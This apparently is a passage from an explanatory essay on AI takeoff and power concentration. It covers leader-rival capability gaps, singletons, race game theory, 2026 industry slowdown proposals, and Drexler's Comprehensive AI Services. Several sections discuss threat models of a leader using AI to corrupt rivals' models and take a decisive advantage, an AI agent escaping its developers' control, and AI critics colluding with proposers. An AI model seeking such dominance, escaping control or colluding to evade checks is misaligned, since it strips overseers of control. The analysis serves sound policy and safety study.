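|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | t | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 2^(t/4) | 2 | 2 |
| Monthly growth rate rises steadily | e^(0.05t²) | 55 | about 4,400 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(24 − t) | 1.33 | 5 |

The formula in the third row comes from Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It describes growth of roughly 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on. Economic models of self-improvement usually assume that capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, and under that assumption anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in one. Capability on the third path never becomes infinite,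 yet for most of the two years the leader's advantage over its rivals is far greater than on the hyperbolic path.

Ord thinks a true singularity is unlikely because each round of improvement must take some minimum time. In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no round can take less than, say, a week, only a finite number fit before any date, so capability stays finite. Ord finds it more plausible that growth would start out exponential at human speed, accelerate to exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off near some ceiling.

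On that path the gap between leader and rival widens, stays constant for a while and then closes. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. If the growth rate of capability also tripled, a developer with a four-month lead would be 8 times as capable as its rival instead of twice as capable. Once the leader reached the ceiling, the rival would catch up, unless the leader had used its advantage to stop the rival.

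These factors mean little without a scale. In chess, players' strengths can be defined so that the ratio between two players' strengths is the odds of one beating the other. A factor of 2 then means winning two games in three, and a factor of 8 means winning eight in nine. Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of strength, so a constant ratio becomes a constant gap in points. Ord warns that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Whichever scale is used, the leader's power depends on what it can do that the rival can't prevent.

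### Whether the lead stays private

The arithmetic also assumes that the leader neither helps nor hinders its rival. Hanson objects that ideas spread. Staff change jobs, companies publish papers, and anyone who can use a product can learn something about how to build one. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats sharing ideas as a choice: projects that trade their advances stay closer together, while one that keeps its best algorithms secret may gain a large advantage over its nearest rival.

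Sharing can even speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Suppose an improvement at any of five companies produces half as much further improvement there in the next cycle, and a fifth as much at each of the four rivals that learn from it. A company working in secret would have a reproduction number of 0.5, so its progress would die out. The five companies together would have a number of 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3, so their progress would accelerate. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without a single winner.

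The limited evidence from 2026 fits this picture reasonably well. Anthropic and OpenAI reported large increases in AI's part in their own research within a few months of each other, so at least two rivals are using AI to help develop AI at the same time. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's growth stands out. But outside investors fund most of these companies' spending, so a company that falls behind can buy more chips as long as investors still believe in it.

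Copying algorithms may help small developers much less than large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic progress has been greatest at large scale. They illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. A developer with 10 units of compute and algorithms of quality 10 has a capability of 100, and stealing algorithms of quality 1,000 would not raise it. A developer with 1,000 units would reach a capability of one million with the same stolen algorithms. This effect would concentrate AI in a few companies with enormous data centres, but it gives no reason to expect only one.

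Falling prices make concentration less likely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect today's kinds of cognitive work to become a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers, which would weaken any firm that relied on old models for its income. Cheaper access to today's capabilities wouldn't help much in a contest such as cyber-defence, where each side needs a system about as good as its opponent's.

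### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

Cunningham and colleagues warn that under rapid acceleration, a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power. The leader would still have to turn its capability into control over others before they caught up. Breaking into rivals' computers and corrupting their models might take days, while buying up the world's chips or winning political power would probably take years. Only the fastest methods would be much use to a leader four months ahead, so its chances depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. The defenders would also have AI systems, perhaps only slightly worse than the attacker's.

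Rivals can also combine. If a leader is twice as capable as each of four rivals, and capabilities add, the four together have twice the leader's capability. If the leader is eight times as capable as each, together they have only half. Adding probably overstates the coalition's strength, since four club chess players who confer don't play as well as a grandmaster. The rivals would also have to notice the danger in time and trust one another enough to act.

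A leader may also decline to press its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. An AI project might be bolder, or its government might take it over first. Opposition at home could also slow the project. Local protests helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

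A world with several leading developers seems more likely than a single winner as long as growth stays close to exponential and leads last only months. A sharp acceleration could change that quickly. It would be most dangerous to rivals if the leader could keep its methods secret and cyberattacks were much easier than defending against them.

### Whether a singleton could hold together

A project that defeated every rival might still fall apart. In *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in Palladium magazine, Wolf Tivy makes a four-part argument that no agent could stay coherent enough to remain a singleton.

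Any agent's values depend on concepts, and those concepts stop fitting the world as the agent changes it. Americans still value liberty, for example, but Tivy thinks the idea is much less clear than it was in the eighteenth century. A superintelligence that transformed the world in a few years would strain the concepts its designers gave it far more.

Any large agent also needs specialised parts, and these parts develop interests of their own. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities compete for resources even when they agree about ultimate values. Tivy imagines data centres on America's east and west coasts ending up in some kind of armed disagreement. He adds that people and states stay united mainly when they face outside resistance, and a singleton by definition would face none.

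Finally, Tivy suggests that stable rational agency may be impossible even in principle. He points to MIRI researchers' failure to design agents that could prove they would keep the same goals as they improved themselves. The researchers ran into mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a consistent formal system able to do ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

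The comparison with human institutions is weaker than it looks. Empires broke up partly because governors wanted things the emperor didn't, and because orders and reports took weeks to arrive. An AI could delegate to copies of itself that start with the same goals, exchange information almost instantly and let the central system inspect their code and memory. It could also protect its goals against accidental changes. If it keeps three copies of a record of them, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in a year, a majority vote has only about a three-in-a-million chance of failing that year. It could also restore any copy that no longer matched the other two.

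Such checks protect the file, but they can't settle how to interpret its words when circumstances change. Copies that learn from different work may also come to interpret the same goal differently. The centre could reset them regularly, but they would then lose the local knowledge they need to work well. Inspection is also limited, because a person or program can read every number in a neural network without understanding what the network will do.

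The mathematical results don't establish as much as Tivy's argument requires. An agent that can't prove its own consistency may still behave consistently for a very long time, just as aircraft software can be reliable without a proof that it will never fail. An agent could also meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton even if its departments quarrelled. Tivy's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a singleton would keep its original values forever than to doubt that one could form. A singleton that lasted only fifty years could still determine whether any rival could emerge after it.

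## The case for a single decision-maker

The best-known reason for wanting one power to prevail comes from the short paper in which Bostrom defines a singleton.

Bostrom starts from the claim that some dangers come from failures to coordinate, even when nobody wants the result. Two states may each go on building weapons because the other does, although both would rather spend the money on something else. Colonists racing one another into space could burn up the resources they hope to claim, as a 1998 model by Hanson predicts. One state or small group might also get far enough ahead in a technology to take an enormous share of the world's resources. This last example is slightly odd, because such a group might itself become a singleton. Bostrom answers that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly.

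The argument also assumes that independent powers are bad at solving such problems, and their record is mixed. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Superintelligence looks more like the biological weapons case, because anyone who cheated could gain a great deal and much of the work happens on private computers.

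A singleton could stop an arms race almost by definition, but it might not want to use its power to solve such problems. Bostrom allows for bad and neutral singletons, so he concludes only that one "of a good type" would have an advantage that a world of many powers may lack. Even a well-meaning singleton might add so much bureaucracy that the harm outweighed the benefits of coordination, and a nation that tried to create one by force could start the war it hoped to prevent.

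Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply this reasoning to AI. Developers who compete to finish first may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait while engineers test controls, and avoid any control that slows their system. A superintelligence might also discover a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. Everyone's safety would then depend on the least careful of those who could build it. If twenty powers each had an independent 99 per cent chance of getting through a decade without using such a weapon, the chance that all twenty would do so would be only about 82 per cent. A single authority that kept the weapon from everyone else would be safer even if it were only 95 per cent reliable.

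### A race between two developers

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to race ahead or hold back while safety research catches up. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

| Developer A | Developer B | Payoffs (A, B) without a fine | Payoffs (A, B) with a fine of 2 for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
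| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without a fine, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, though both could have had 3 by holding back. With the fine, a racer gets 2 instead of 3 against a developer that holds back, and −1 instead of 0 against one that races. Both developers then do better by holding back, so neither pays the fine.

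Any fine above 1 would deter racing if the enforcer caught every racer. If it catches only half of them, a fine of 2 costs a racer 1 on average, which only cancels the gain. If a lone racer stood to get 100 instead of 4, because it could then dominate everyone else, the fine would have to exceed 97 even if the enforcer caught every racer. The enforcer would also have to collect it before the racer became too powerful to punish.

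Many people in the industry think they are in a race of this kind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research across the field.

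### From an enforcer to a ruler

The enforcer in the example needs power over only one decision. It has to find out who is racing and penalize them enough that racing isn't worthwhile. It doesn't have to set taxes, run schools or decide how much infection risk a month of lessons is worth. An inspectorate and a court could do the job instead of a machine if they worked quickly enough.

One possible argument for expanding this enforcer into a general ruler is that many serious problems have the same structure and affect one another so much that separate enforcers would get in each other's way. A more worrying argument is that an enforcer must be able to penalize the strongest player, and an agency that can coerce both the United States and China over AI can probably coerce them over almost anything, whatever its founding treaty says. Governments could reduce this danger by having one body inspect,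 another judge, and the member states apply the penalty together. But a penalty that depends on the members' agreement may never arrive, especially if the offender is one of the largest members.

A singleton could still rule very lightly. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that enforces only a few background conditions, such as security, and that people would hardly notice from day to day. Even a moral code might be enough to create a singleton if its followers gave one another preferential treatment, because outsiders would then have a selfish reason to adopt it.

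The race example gives even less support to an integrated mind that reasons about everything. In the example, everybody knows that holding back is better, but in reality someone has to judge whether a pause in AI development will prevent a disaster or delay a cure. An enforcer that judges badly will fine the wrong people. A case for one integrated mind would have to show that such a mind could make these judgements better than several institutions that can criticise one another.

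The payoffs also show how much depends on the singleton being a good one. Coordination gains each developer 2, so an enforcer leaves them better off than racing only if each loses less than 2 in taxes and freedom. Suppose the enforcer imposes no such losses but might become a tyrant and leave each of them with −10. They should accept it only if the chance of tyranny is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. If tyranny would leave them with −100, the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

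### Tyranny, single failures and the first attempt

People who want many AIs under many owners often think the chance of tyranny is well above such limits. Some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century happened because one leader or party had too much power, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. One possible reply is that independent powers fought the two world wars against one another, and that a democratic world republic would be a singleton too. This reply is fair but incomplete, because past dictators needed soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, and a ruler with obedient machines would not. A world republic would therefore need some way to stop its own leaders from taking over those machines, and no foreign power could help if it failed.

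Bostrom's own main worry about a singleton is that everyone suffers if it goes bad, whereas when one state among many goes bad, the others carry on. This is compatible with the calculation in which one authority was safer than twenty, because the safer arrangement depends on how far a failure spreads. If one of twenty states adopts a ruinous farming policy, people in that state go hungry, but if it releases an engineered plague, people die in all twenty. So there is a good case for central control of a few weapons and a poor one for central control of farms.

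A singleton that can defeat every threat to its supremacy can also defeat attempts to correct its goals, so its makers may have to get them right the first time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world of many superintelligences is probably safer for this reason. In their thought experiment, each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would be aligned, and people might survive in a coalition with them, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

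The example assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently, in which case at least one of a hundred would almost certainly be aligned. But if companies trained all hundred by similar methods, one flaw could misalign them all, and the chance that none is aligned could be close to 90 per cent. Even if a tenth were aligned, that might not be enough, since the other nine-tenths could also form a coalition.

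The 10 per cent chance of alignment might depend on how many developers are competing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, because the risk depends on how people build it. A project without rivals could spend ten years on safety research, which a hundred competing projects would find very hard to do. If those ten years raised the chance from 10 to 60 per cent, the single system would look much better. However, a project without rivals might become complacent, and nobody else would be in a position to point out its mistakes.

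Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that many superintelligences might fight one another for a long time, with people as civilian casualties. If such conflict is likely enough, they say, a single gamble on one system could be safer. For example, if war between AIs had a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, the total risk would reach 90 per cent after about 114 years, which equals the risk of the single gamble. This comparison assumes that a single system that started out aligned would stay aligned throughout. They still tentatively prefer many systems, which is reasonable if lasting conflict is rare, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

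A singleton would also lose the benefit of neighbours. Bostrom points out that a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, pick up technology from abroad or face invasion. Its reformers can also point to a country that does better. When Deng Xiaoping began to open up China's economy in 1978, he could see how much richer Singapore had become. Under a singleton, no such example would exist unless the singleton allowed it. Bostrom replies that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself. This would help with honest mistakes about farming or schooling, but it would do much less about a singleton with bad goals, which could close down any region that embarrassed it, perhaps permanently.

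### Treaties, joint projects and narrow enforcement

Rivals can sometimes hold back without a higher authority. Suppose the two developers face the same choice repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, after which it always races. A developer that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, but gets 2 less in every later round. Holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one in three. Many treaties survive in roughly this way without a world police force. This strategy works only if each side can see what the other did, and if cheating once doesn't end the contest. A developer that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage by racing would have little reason to fear retaliation.

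Racing may also be less tempting than the example assumes. If a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, because it might lose control of its own system, each developer prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. The developers then need only reliable evidence of whether the other is racing, not a fine. A treaty that gave inspectors access to laboratories and data centres might be enough.

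A joint project would remove the race by turning the competitors into partners. A partnership that added up both members' payoffs would get 6 if both held back, 4 if one raced and 2 if both raced, so it would hold back without any fine. Such a partnership is hard to form. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but the Soviet Union refused to give up its own programme while the Americans still had the bomb. Partners in an AI project would also have to agree on who could use the result, and the project might become the singleton that some of them feared.

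Amodei has proposed a looser arrangement. According to *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, he wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate AI development, safety standards and access to chips. This could ease the race among its members but might leave an equally intense one between the coalition and China.

Narrow enforcement fits the race example best. Bostrom and colleagues say it could involve central control of the dangerous technology itself, or a monitoring system that detects and stops any move to use it for destruction. Today an inspectorate might need to watch only a few companies with enormous data centres. But if AI gets cheaper as fast as Genewein and colleagues expect, a household may in ten years be able to afford work that only a very large company can pay for now. To control that capability, an inspectorate would have to watch almost everyone, and enforcement would no longer be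 narrow in any sense that protects people's freedom.

### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Some companies have since slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the simple race, neither company would have done this. Perhaps a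 delay of a few weeks does little to weaken a company's position, or perhaps both companies think racing is dangerous even for the winner. If they do, trustworthy evidence about rivals would achieve much of what an enforcer would.

That evidence is mostly missing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blog accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic also described a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's smaller internal research projects continued throughout, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

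On 30 November both companies asked for rules that would bind everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's plan for a US law covering only the most advanced developers. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and regulators could block the training or release of a dangerous model. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. Amodei thinks voluntary rules aren't enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

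In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. An enforcer would therefore struggle to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold.

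Both companies' proposals are closer to the narrow enforcer in the race, with many developers still competing below it. Neither company is asking for a singleton, and OpenAI says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A private agreement to slow down might not be a lawful substitute, because a court could treat the rivals who made it as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

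A law also has opponents. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb costs that small developers of custom models can't. Applying the law only to the most advanced developers would partly answer this objection, but Amodei doesn't specify a cutoff. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that at the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

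An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. An analyst in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says that for the channel to work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. As of 19 November, the two governments had not yet settled the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

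Trump and Xi met again that week in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips days before the meeting.

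An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI agent that has escaped its developers' control for a deliberate attack. But it wouldn't let either government check how fast the other is developing AI, and it wouldn't penalize either one for racing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

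## Specialised AI services in place of one agent

Treaties and enforcers matter most if somebody might build a system able to dominate everyone else. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building one. His alternative is a full range of bounded AI systems, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

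Drexler begins with what AI systems do. A translation program receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. He calls this a service, meaning a task that somebody wants done with limited time and resources.

Research and development also consists of tasks. To build a translation program, engineers choose a design for its neural network, adjust the settings that control training, run tests and fix faults. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can eventually automate these too. In an earlier talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) pointed out that AI systems were already designing some neural networks better than human experts could.

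Each improvement then helps engineers build other services. Suppose an AI system finds a training method that needs half as much data. Engineers can use that method to train systems that translate text, read medical scans or search for still better training methods. Progress can accelerate this way even if no system rewrites itself, much as better machine tools helped people build still better ones. Drexler thinks this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, because an agent that redesigned itself would be harder to build.

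On this account, general ability belongs to the collection of services as a whole. Even if no existing service can read eighteenth-century Norwegian handwriting, the collection can gain one that does, as long as it includes a service that develops new services.

CAIS allows for agents as products of AI development, but they needn't run the development process. A self-driving car plans and acts, and Drexler expects many products like it. The maker, not the car, develops the next version by combining the experience of a whole fleet, training the new version centrally and testing it before release.

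An AI system can have broad knowledge and still have a limited task. A system that translates chemistry textbooks does better if it knows chemistry, and a superintelligent translator might know almost everything. It would still have no use for money or power, because its task ends when the translation is finished. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. Drexler notes that this allows a highly intelligent machine to have limited goals, although people usually cite the thesis to show that such a machine could have terrible ones.

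### A painkiller designed by services

Suppose a health ministry wants a painkiller that is less addictive than opioids. One AI service searches the medical literature and lists five proteins that carry pain signals. Doctors and chemists choose one. A design service proposes molecules that might block it, a toxicity service rejects the dangerous molecules, and a manufacturing service works out how to make the rest.

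Two candidate drugs remain after laboratory tests. A forecasting service predicts that candidate A will relieve pain in 70 per cent of patients and damage the liver in 1 per cent, compared with 55 per cent and 0.1 per cent for candidate B. Among 10,000 patients, choosing A would mean relief for 1,500 more people and liver damage for 90 more. A better service could make these forecasts more accurate, but a committee of doctors and patients decides whether the additional relief justifies the additional liver damage. Other services then plan the clinical trial, and a regulator decides whether to allow it.

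For important decisions, Drexler recommends this pattern, in which the AI offers several excellent options with different trade-offs and people pick one. He also proposes models trained on sources such as news, law and fiction to predict what people would approve of. The ministry might learn from such a model that the public would object to a trial on prisoners.

The main promise for human welfare is that people keep setting the goals. The design service needs a goal about molecules and the trial service needs one about evidence, so nobody has to give a machine a complete account of a good life. If the toxicity service keeps making mistakes, the ministry can replace it or compare its forecasts with a competitor's.

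But the ministry may set the wrong goal. None of these services is responsible for noticing that the country could relieve more pain by hiring physiotherapists. A poor country may not be able to commission a painkiller. The division of labour also depends on weak links between the parts of the task, which Simon called near-decomposability. A drug's toxicity depends on the dose, and the dose depends on how well the drug works, so the design and toxicity services may have to exchange results many times.

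### Tools, agents and the pressure to act alone

Researchers debated tools and agents well before CAIS. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people will prefer systems that act, and that a system free to choose its own experiments and calculations will also become more intelligent.

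The commercial part of Branwen's argument is strong. Suppose the painkiller needs 1,000 rounds of redesign, each lasting a minute. Software could finish them in under 17 hours, but if a chemist approved one round a day, the work would take almost three years.

Drexler thinks people can guide and monitor the work from outside the fastest loop without taking part in it, and he doesn't want them to approve every round. He also sees little competitive pressure to hand the largest decisions to AI, because strategy unfolds slowly and leaders don't like giving up power. This argument is convincing for a president's decisions but less so for the thousands of smaller ones that together determine what a company does, since a manager whose rival answers customers in a second can't spend a day on each reply.

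Services are also easy to assemble into an agent. Someone could connect the painkiller services in a loop, add a planning service and a bank account, and tell the planner to increase profits. The system would then choose a drug without the committee, and it would pick candidate A if patients with liver damage were unlikely to sue. The whole system would pursue an open-ended goal even if each component still had a bounded task.

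Drexler accepts that services could make dangerous agents easier to build, but argues that AI-based security services could constrain even a superintelligent agent. This depends on defenders using those services before somebody builds the agent. He also says that researchers need to study how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among services. In his talk, Drexler conceded that there is no sharp line between services and agents. He would call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed towards goals. The most important conditions for CAIS are that a system's task ends and that people chose the task.

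Bad actors may not need an agent to do harm. A service that screens out toxic molecules, for example, could help a poisoner find them. Drexler lists misuse and addictive services among the "ample risks" of his model. He said in 2018 that he worried less about whether organisations would build aligned AI than about whether the organisations themselves were aligned with general goals. CAIS therefore turns part of the alignment problem into a problem about institutions, which people have long tried to solve with mixed results.

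Drexler later proposed "open agencies", in which separate AI systems play different roles in making and carrying out a plan. For the painkiller, several models would propose trial designs, others would compete to find flaws in them, people would choose among them, and further systems would carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan. A critic with no memory of earlier dealings would find it hard to develop a habit of covering for the proposer. This is a good defence against collusion, but a critic and proposer that are copies of one model may miss the same mistake without colluding.

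### What broad training changes

In 2018 Drexler doubted that learning everything could be a single task, and asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the movements of a tennis-playing robot. Part of the answer has since come from language models. A model that learns to predict the next word in chemistry papers and Greek grammars acquires knowledge of both subjects from one simple training objective, but it would need more than that objective to control a robot playing tennis.

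Broad training can also reduce the training that narrow skills require. Suppose each of ten jobs takes 60 units of training in shared skills, such as reading and arithmetic, and 40 units in skills of its own. Ten separate systems need 1,000 units in total, while one system that learns the shared skills once needs 460. The reduction is smaller if learning one subject, such as Greek, makes the system worse at another, such as chemistry, which researchers call negative transfer.

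Drexler has accepted much of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he now thinks general ability makes specialisation easier, because a company can adapt one model to many jobs with extra training or instructions. He concedes that this significantly weakens his claim that general agents would be more complex than services. One model can still provide many separate services. However, a model adapted for translation also has the skills to write malicious software, and mostly its training, instructions and access limits restrict it to translation.

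### What no-free-lunch theorems show

Some researchers think mathematics guarantees that specialised AI systems will outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready helped to establish in the 1990s.

Suppose a chemist has tested whether a substance dissolves at three temperatures and must predict the result at a fourth. If the substance is equally likely to dissolve or not at the fourth, whatever the first three results were, then predicting the most common result so far is right half the time, and so is predicting the least common one. More generally, if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases, on average. A method can do better only by making assumptions about the world that happen to be true.

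In the real world, some patterns are far more likely than others. Salt that dissolves at 20, 30 and 40 degrees will almost certainly dissolve at 50. A learner that expects gradual change will do well in chemistry, medicine and engineering. The theorems also apply to specialists. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would do no better than guessing if its performance were averaged over every conceivable chemistry. The theorems rule out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but they don't show that a specialist will beat a broad system on the problems people actually have.

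Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, rely partly on these theorems. They argue that even people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other humans, since ordinary computers now play much better. They propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

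Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that human brains are general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention. Both points can be true, and neither determines how many AI systems to build. A useful generalist would have to cover the tasks people care about, a tiny fraction of those a computer could perform.

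They also argue that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that tasks don't share skills, but in the earlier example one system learned ten jobs using less than half the resources that ten specialists needed. Their best evidence is AlphaFold, which succeeded because its makers concentrated on a single problem. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match it, unless the AI sends each job to a specialised part of itself. That exception matters because it allows one system under one owner to contain all the specialists. They don't say who decides which tasks are useful, although human welfare depends heavily on the answer.

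### The formal case for many agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a system of specialised agents will outperform one large model. They call one of their results the "Average Trap". Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, θ, and its error is θ² in chemistry and 9(θ − 1)² in law. A chemistry specialist can set θ to 0 and a law specialist can set it to 1, so neither makes any error. A model that must use the same θ for both subjects does best at θ = 0.9, where its average error is 0.45.

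If the model has two adjustable numbers and can tell the subjects apart, it can use 0 for chemistry and 1 for law instead of compromising on one value for both. Liao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that different tasks have different best settings. That may be true of a small model, but a very large network usually has many equally good settings for each task, and some may suit every task.

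They also compare how much data the two designs need. By their formulas, ignoring constants, a single learner needs about (1/ε)^D examples to reduce its error to ε on a problem with D dimensions. If K agents divide the problem into tasks of at most d dimensions, they need about (K/ε)^d. With D = 20, d = 4, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the single learner needs 10^20 examples and the agents need 10^8.

Most of this gap comes from the set-up. The single learner has to search all twenty dimensions without any information about the problem's structure, while each agent starts with a simple task that somebody has already separated from the others. If the data have such a simple structure, one network may be able to learn it too.

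The system also needs a router to send each question to the right agent. Liao and colleagues first treat routing errors as negligible, then estimate them. If a neural network does the routing, the estimated error rate grows with the square root of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies it by ten, unless the router gets 100 times as many training examples. They conclude that an intermediate number of agents is best. But in their formula, both parts of the error increase with the number of agents, so adding agents helps only if dividing the work more finely also makes the tasks simpler.

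Liao and colleagues' account of why groups of agents often fail is more useful. If eight agents work in sequence and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all eight succeed only 66 per cent of the time. A checker that catches and repairs nine out of ten failures at each step raises this to 96 per cent. They recommend placing such checks after long chains and before critical decisions. They also cite the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex as early examples of the agentic approach. But both run on general-purpose models, so their success is better evidence for dividing up work than for training narrow models.

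### Whether small specialists are cheaper

Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton (2026) make a more practical case for specialists in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They argue that today's large language models use too much energy and reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already written down exact rules. They propose "domain-specific superintelligence", in which small models learn from similar structures in other fields, such as knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts joined by named relationships. To evaluate a new drug, a small general model would divide the question between specialist models in biochemistry and law, which would then reconcile their findings.

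This works only if experts can write down the important structure of each field. AlphaGeometry, an AI system that solves olympiad geometry problems, benefits from a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Medicine has no equivalent for deciding how much pain is worth a risk to the liver. Some of a good doctor's knowledge may also be tacit, as Hayek argued, and so be missing from the graph. The small general model must also divide the question correctly, which may require much of the understanding that its designers hoped to leave to the specialists.

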